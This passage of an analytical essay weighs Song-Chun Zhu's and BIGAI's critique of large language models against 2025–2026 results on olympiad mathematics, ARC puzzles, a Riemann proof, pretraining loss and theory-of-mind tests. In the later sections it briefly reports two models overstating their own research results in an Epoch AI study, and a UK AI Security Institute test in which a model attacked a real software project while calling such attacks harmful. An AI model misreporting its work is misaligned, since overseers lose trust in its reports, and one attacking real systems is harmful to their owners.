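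The fifth benchmark is a seating problem. An agent talks to a group of guests to learn their preferences, explores the room, and then proposes and revises a seating plan. The benchmark has 7,000 problems built from five settings and 59 characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of ten models with 47.8, ahead of o3 (43.1) and GPT-5 (42.7), while GPT-4o mini got 19.3. The scores separate the models much better here, so the test seems to measure a real difference in ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.7 on keeping apart guests who were in conflict but only 40.6 on preferences that depended on the physical room, which is decent evidence for the view that LLMs are weaker at spatial reasoning than at conversation.

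None of these results include Tong Tong or any other agent built on the CUV framework. BIGAI made both Tong Tong and the test, so running the agent on the test should be fairly easy. This would be the most useful comparison BIGAI could publish, although a win would be less convincing on BIGAI's own test.

### How much of the Tong Test TongSIM carries out

TongSIM provides much of the environment that the Tong Test calls for. Its agents have bodies, objects respond to them, people can join through virtual reality, and several of its benchmarks combine physical and social demands.

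Sun and colleagues' pipeline falls well short of infinite task generation. A program cuts existing homes into rooms, joins them at the doors in new combinations, moves the furniture and swaps objects for others of the same kind. Designers then remove the results that make no sense. This produces many homes, but the agent's tasks in them stay the same, such as clearing paper balls or packing a suitcase. Sun and colleagues criticise earlier task generators for embodied simulators because most vary only scenes, objects or layouts, but much the same criticism applies to their own pipeline. Researchers can program new tasks by hand, which is useful but is not what Peng and colleagues promised in 2023.

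None of the five benchmarks scores values. Each gives the agent a goal, so none can show what it would do unprompted. The closest measure is in the seating problem, where Sun and colleagues subtract the share of weak preferences an agent satisfies from the share of strong ones. GPT-5 had the largest gap, 15.4 points, which shows some skill at responding to what matters most to the guests but doesn't show that GPT-5 cares about them.

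### How separate the alternative route is

TongSIM also depends on the technology Zhu criticises. A mixture of fixed rules and LLMs controls its background characters, vision-language models make higher-level decisions for its crowds, and LLMs play the guests in the seating problem. Sun and colleagues also suggest that users try an "LLM-Brain" for planning, with a separate controller for movement.

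A defender of Zhu could answer that only the agent under test needs a designed mind, because the other characters are just part of the setting. That is a good answer for a test of navigation, but a weaker one for a test of social intelligence, which Zhu in July 2026 called the last barrier to AGI. An agent that grows up among characters run by LLMs learns how people behave from LLMs. If such models only rearrange patterns in text, as Ma and colleagues argued in *Brain in a Vat*, then what the agent learns about people comes from those patterns at second hand. If the agent does acquire social intelligence this way, the patterns must contain more about people than Zhu allows.

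In November 2026 a chip company that Zhu initiated raised several hundred million yuan, partly from BIGAI. 王 (2026) reported in *朱松纯联手海光四代架构负责人创业，通芯智能获数亿元融资，主打原生AGI芯片架构* that the company plans a "native AGI architecture" that would also run large models in the cloud. This may simply be good business, since most of the demand is for large models.

### Learning from little data

The "small data" half of Zhu's slogan has the least evidence. The success of DeepSeek, a cheaply trained Chinese chatbot, shows at most that LLMs can work with less computation, because DeepSeek is an LLM. The *Science* feature nevertheless presents it as welcome news for Zhu.

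BIGAI's recent systems often learn from a lot of data, which is sensible engineering but is also the "big data" approach. TongSIM runs many copies of a room at once, 48 in one illustration, so that an agent can gather experience faster. The expressive robot face that BIGAI exhibited beside Tong Xiaoyu uses a model trained on a large collection of videos of human faces, according to *China Science Daily*. Sun and colleagues do not say how much experience the paper-ball program needed to reach its 60 per cent.

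An experiment published in *Science Robotics* in 2022, before Zhu's critique, is closer to the slogan. Luyao Yuan, Zhu and colleagues designed a game in which a person commands a team of robot scouts. The scouts must infer how much the commander values each goal, such as saving time or exploring more ground. They propose plans, explain them, and estimate these priorities from which proposals the commander accepts. They can do this within a single game, without a large set of labelled examples.

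They can learn quickly because the designers had already specified which goals might matter, so they only have to learn the relative weights. This is a legitimate advantage of a designed architecture, and probably the best argument for one. But it gets harder to use as tasks become more open-ended, because nobody can list in advance everything that a person in a household might care about.

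## Checking the 2023 claims against the models of 2025 and 2026

BIGAI has published little that could settle Claim 4, but Claims 2 and 3 are about language models, which researchers have tested constantly since 2023. Claim 2, that models that learn from the statistics of text cannot reason reliably, is the easier of the two to check because Ma and colleagues supported it with a long list of test scores in *Brain in a Vat*.

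### Mathematics

The Microsoft researchers had reported that GPT-4 could solve a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. Ma and colleagues objected that the researchers had greatly simplified the problem, and gave GPT-4 the original. The original problem asks for every function f from positive numbers to positive numbers such that for each x exactly one y satisfies xf(y) + yf(x) ≤ 2.

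GPT-4 gave the right answer, f(x) = 1/x, but its proof was wrong. The main step is to show that the y paired with x must be x itself, and GPT-4 used invalid algebra to do this. A correct argument takes a few lines. Suppose y is different from x. Then x does not pair with itself, so 2xf(x) > 2, which means f(x) > 1/x. Similarly, f(y) > 1/y. But then xf(y) + yf(x) > x/y + y/x ≥ 2, which contradicts the condition.

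Ma and colleagues also reproduced figures from Wu and colleagues (2023), who tested GPT-4 on 1,192 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a collection of school competition questions. GPT-4 solved 29 per cent unaided and 45 per cent with the help of a chat setup.

In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Olympiad coordinators marked Google's proofs, and former medallists marked OpenAI's. The problems were new, so the models could not have memorised the solutions.

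The Riemann hypothesis is a much harder case. It limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate, and it had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof checkers the next day.

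MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Even with this guidance, the proof counts heavily against the view that a model's output is confined to its training data, since no training text contained it. Most mathematicians recombine known ideas, which weakens the objection a defender of Zhu could raise that Claude did the same.

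### Abstract puzzles and causes

ARC is a set of puzzles by François Chollet. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Gendron and colleagues (2023), whose study is also in Ma and colleagues' review, turned the grids into text and found that GPT-4 solved 12 per cent of the puzzles.

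The ARC tests have since become harder. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* by Chollet and colleagues. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, verified a score of 95.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the Blicket machine. It puts the solver in small game-like environments without instructions, so the solver has to act to find out what its actions do and what the goal is. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, Astra scored 100 per cent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent in the standard one. The difference of about 30 points shows that such scores depend partly on the interface, as with BIGAI's adapter. But even at the lower score, a model without a body learned new rules by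 experiment, which Ma and colleagues had thought LLMs could not do.

Claim 2 predicted that models would struggle most when testers keep a problem's logic but remove its familiar words. Tang and colleagues (2023) had done this by replacing words such as "bear" and "squirrel" with codes such as "e4". Ma and colleagues overstate the result when they say that the scores fell close to chance. ChatGPT's score on deduction did fall to 52.6 per cent, where guessing would give 50.1, but GPT-4's fell only from 79.2 to 68.8. GPT-4's score fell much further on induction, inferring a rule from cases, from 52.5 to 9.3. The ARC grids also require induction without familiar words, so the later ARC scores are fairly direct evidence that models have overcome this weakness.

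The evidence on causal reasoning is less direct. Each question in Corr2Cause, a test by Jin and colleagues (2023), lists which variables are correlated, and the model has to answer whether a causal statement follows. The main score is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct and R is the share of true statements it finds. GPT-4 had P = 20.9 and R = 47.7 per cent, which gives an F1 of 29.1. Random guessing scored 20.4. Models that Jin and colleagues trained on the task did better, but their scores fell when the variables were renamed or the question was rephrased.

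Corr2Cause tests deduction, because formal rules determine every answer. A model that can write olympiad proofs should be able to solve it, and success on ARC-AGI-3 requires some grasp of cause and effect. But this is an inference from other tests, and current models' scores on Corr2Cause questions with newly renamed variables would be better evidence.

### Two chatbots that could not stop thanking each other

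Ma and colleagues ran one small experiment of their own. They opened a conversation with the remark that it was hot, then let two GPT-4 sessions continue it. One session recommended sunscreen and the other suggested ice cream. The sessions then repeatedly thanked each other and exchanged wishes for a good day. Ma and colleagues took the loop as a sign that the models' words lacked grounding.

A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be a polite assistant, and here two assistants had nobody to assist and no way to end the conversation. Two polite people who couldn't hang up the phone might sound much the same.

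Later models behave similarly. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that two copies of the model, left to talk freely, usually drifted into discussing consciousness and then into gratitude and spiritual language, sometimes ending in emoji or silence. Opus 4 was far better at reasoning than GPT-4, so the drift is a poor guide to reasoning ability. Testing the grounding explanation would require giving the two models something in the world to observe or do together, and comparing the result with that of a purely verbal task. If the verbal task also stopped the loop, the cause would be the lack of a task rather than the lack of grounding.

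### The Tong Test's features one by one

Results from other tests cannot be converted into the Tong Test's six numbers, but they do bear on its five features.

**Infinite tasks.** An LLM accepts any task that someone can put into words, so the range of tasks it can attempt doesn't depend on a designer's library of objects. But the models that BIGAI tested in 2025 did badly on most of the household tasks, though the interface may have contributed to this.

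**Causal understanding.** ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence here, with the reservations above.

**Embodiment.** Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5* in November 2026. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success, which is impressive reliability on a narrow job. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published the same month by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, is more relevant to Zhu's claims. It tested general-purpose language models by giving them control of a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That failure rate is too high for a household robot, but the success rate is surprisingly high if text-trained models are as cut off from the physical world as the people in the vats.

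**Self-set tasks.** Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models a total of 18 times in a continuous loop with a memory and no assigned task. Some planned and carried out their own projects, while others investigated or philosophised about their own workings. Several models did the same kind of thing in every run, which looks a little like the lasting preferences that Peng and colleagues call values. But someone had to build the loop, and a text-only experiment can't test whether a model would notice a crying baby.

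Setting a worthwhile task is harder than setting just any task. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that it had asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The researchers supplied the goal, and the models chose what to try. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. This is probably the best recent evidence for a weaker version of Claim 2, which is that models can reason about new situations but not yet dependably on open-ended problems.

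**Values.** In a test that the UK AI Security Institute described in October 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project just as often when told that the target was real. Yet when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

### Scale and method

Claim 3 is that more parameters, data and computation alone will not produce AGI. Since 2023, developers have made models larger, but they have also trained them on images, given them tools, and added a long stage of reinforcement learning. In that stage, a model attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing programs, an automatic check or a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

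OpenAI published data in November 2026 that help to separate the two influences. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its success by the loss on text the model has not seen:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

In this formula, p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text xᵢ after seeing the pieces before it, and N is the number of pieces. A lower loss means better prediction. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. So if two models have the same loss but different abilities, something other than pretraining made the difference. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) compares the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on an index of general capability.

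| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired the model. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 gained 22 with almost no change in loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. The wider timing is consistent with that explanation, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the pace of progress has nearly doubled since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models began to appear.

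In 2025, Zhu could have said that pretraining had stalled, as he had warned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's data as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, so the exact ratio is somewhat uncertain.

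The loss figures do not show whether larger training runs or better methods caused the acceleration. Kaplan credits methods with most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *My picture of the present in AI* roughly estimates that algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of progress, and computation and data for the rest.

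The contributions of scale and algorithms are harder to separate than such percentages suggest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help very little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. For example, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer was equivalent to a 6-fold increase in computation at about 10¹⁵ operations and a 28-fold increase at about 10¹⁷. The gain from such a method depends on the algorithm and the scale together, so it can't be credited to just one of them. Reinforcement learning also takes computation, and developers have scaled it up as well.

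Read literally, Claim 3 looks right so far, since the developers who made the most progress did not rely on size alone. Their additions also have something in common with Zhu's ideas. Ma and colleagues had argued that knowledge comes from repeated trial and error as well as from reading, and reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Kaplan notes that this stage of training also teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which is at least an attempt to give them values.

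The claim has done much worse as practical advice, because a developer who abandoned LLMs in 2023 would have missed the olympiad medals and the ARC scores. Zhu said that LLMs were the wrong foundation, not merely that they needed better training, but the gains came from building on them. Developers kept the same general kind of network, ran the trial and error mostly in text and code, and did not need the designed cognitive architecture that Zhu considers essential.

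### Two meanings of "small data"

Zhu's slogan about small data does not distinguish between the data a system uses in training and the data it needs for a new task. He is clearly right that large language models use far more training data than people do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person who heard 20,000 words a day for 20 years would hear about 146 million, so the models had tens of thousands of times as much.

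However, a trained LLM may need very little data for a new task. An ARC puzzle supplies about three examples. The crow also began with a brain that evolution had shaped, and pretraining could be seen as playing the same part for an LLM. The comparison is imperfect because developers can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, in which case it isn't learning from three examples alone. The interactive environments of ARC-AGI-3 reduce this problem but don't remove it. Zhu's preference for learning from less data has more force where useful records are scarce, as with the feel of a slippery cup.

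### Zhu's replies and the laboratories' answer

Zhu has kept to his position, though he has stated it sometimes more mildly and sometimes more harshly. In a January 2025 interview with the journalist Yuan Yuan (2025), *Song-Chun Zhu*, he called it a misconception that general AI is simply big data, big computation and large models. He said that this view neglected new algorithms and the quality of data, and that China should explore several routes. Kaplan could agree with most of that. Zhu also counted the "massive data resources" of China's large population as an advantage for training models, which seems inconsistent with his advocacy of small data.

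By July 2026, Zhu granted in his interview with 晓静 that LLMs had made progress in language and tool use, but he still saw an "essential gap" between them and AGI. He was blunter in his speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that month, published as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026). He described an LLM as essentially a tool for matching statistical patterns, without real understanding, reasoning or grasp of causes. He also treated the scaling law as marketing and said that more and more people admitted that scale alone would not lead to AGI.

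The word "real" makes this version of Claim 2 very hard to test. If a correct proof of a new theorem does not count as evidence of real reasoning, Zhu needs to say what would. He gave the speech four months before the Riemann proof, but a year after the olympiad results. He also said that violent swings in technology shares had confirmed his doubts about the large-model route. Share prices reflect expected profits, which can fall while a company's models improve.

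The laboratories reply that nobody had to understand the mind first. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made this case in a September 2026 essay. According to 观察者网's summary, *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), many people had expected human-like thinking to require a breakthrough in cognitive science, but the main force behind AI's advances was more computation. Kaplan gives computation less of the credit than Pachocki does, but still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Pachocki also concedes in the essay that no laboratory has solved how to monitor and align these systems. That leaves some room for Zhu's argument that an explicit architecture is easier to control, although BIGAI has yet to demonstrate this with an agent of comparable ability.

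### Is social intelligence the last barrier?

In 2026 Zhu put more weight on social intelligence, the understanding of what other people believe, want and expect, and called it the last barrier to AGI. Tests from 2023 gave this view some support. In one example that Ma and colleagues reproduce, Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not seen the move. This was apparently the answer to a famous puzzle in which the first person leaves the room before the object is moved. Shapira and colleagues (2023) concluded that models had some ability to reason about beliefs but relied on shallow shortcuts.

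Strachan and colleagues compared models with 1,907 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024). GPT-4 matched or beat the human average on tests of false beliefs, hints and misdirection, but did worse at recognising when someone had said something tactless. Follow-up questions suggested that it often understood the situation but was reluctant to commit to an answer. Results like these make it hard to argue that models trained on text have no social understanding, though reading a short story about a person is much easier than dealing with that person in daily life.

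BIGAI's own seating problem also fits poorly with the idea that social intelligence is the last barrier, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had more trouble with the layout of the room than with the guests' quarrels. The models also failed Epoch AI's research task, which had no social element. Social intelligence may be a barrier, but others seem at least as hard to overcome.

Some researchers who share Zhu's diagnosis propose a different remedy. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes social intelligence as a long-missing part of AGI, according to 机器之心's *社会智能补上AGI第三极* (2026). It has built a test, SoMBench, to find a model's social weaknesses, and a family of models, Zing, that train on what the test finds. The team wants to add social understanding to existing large models, as developers did with reasoning. If this works outside the team's own test, models will have gained through further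 training an ability that Zhu expects to require a new kind of agent.
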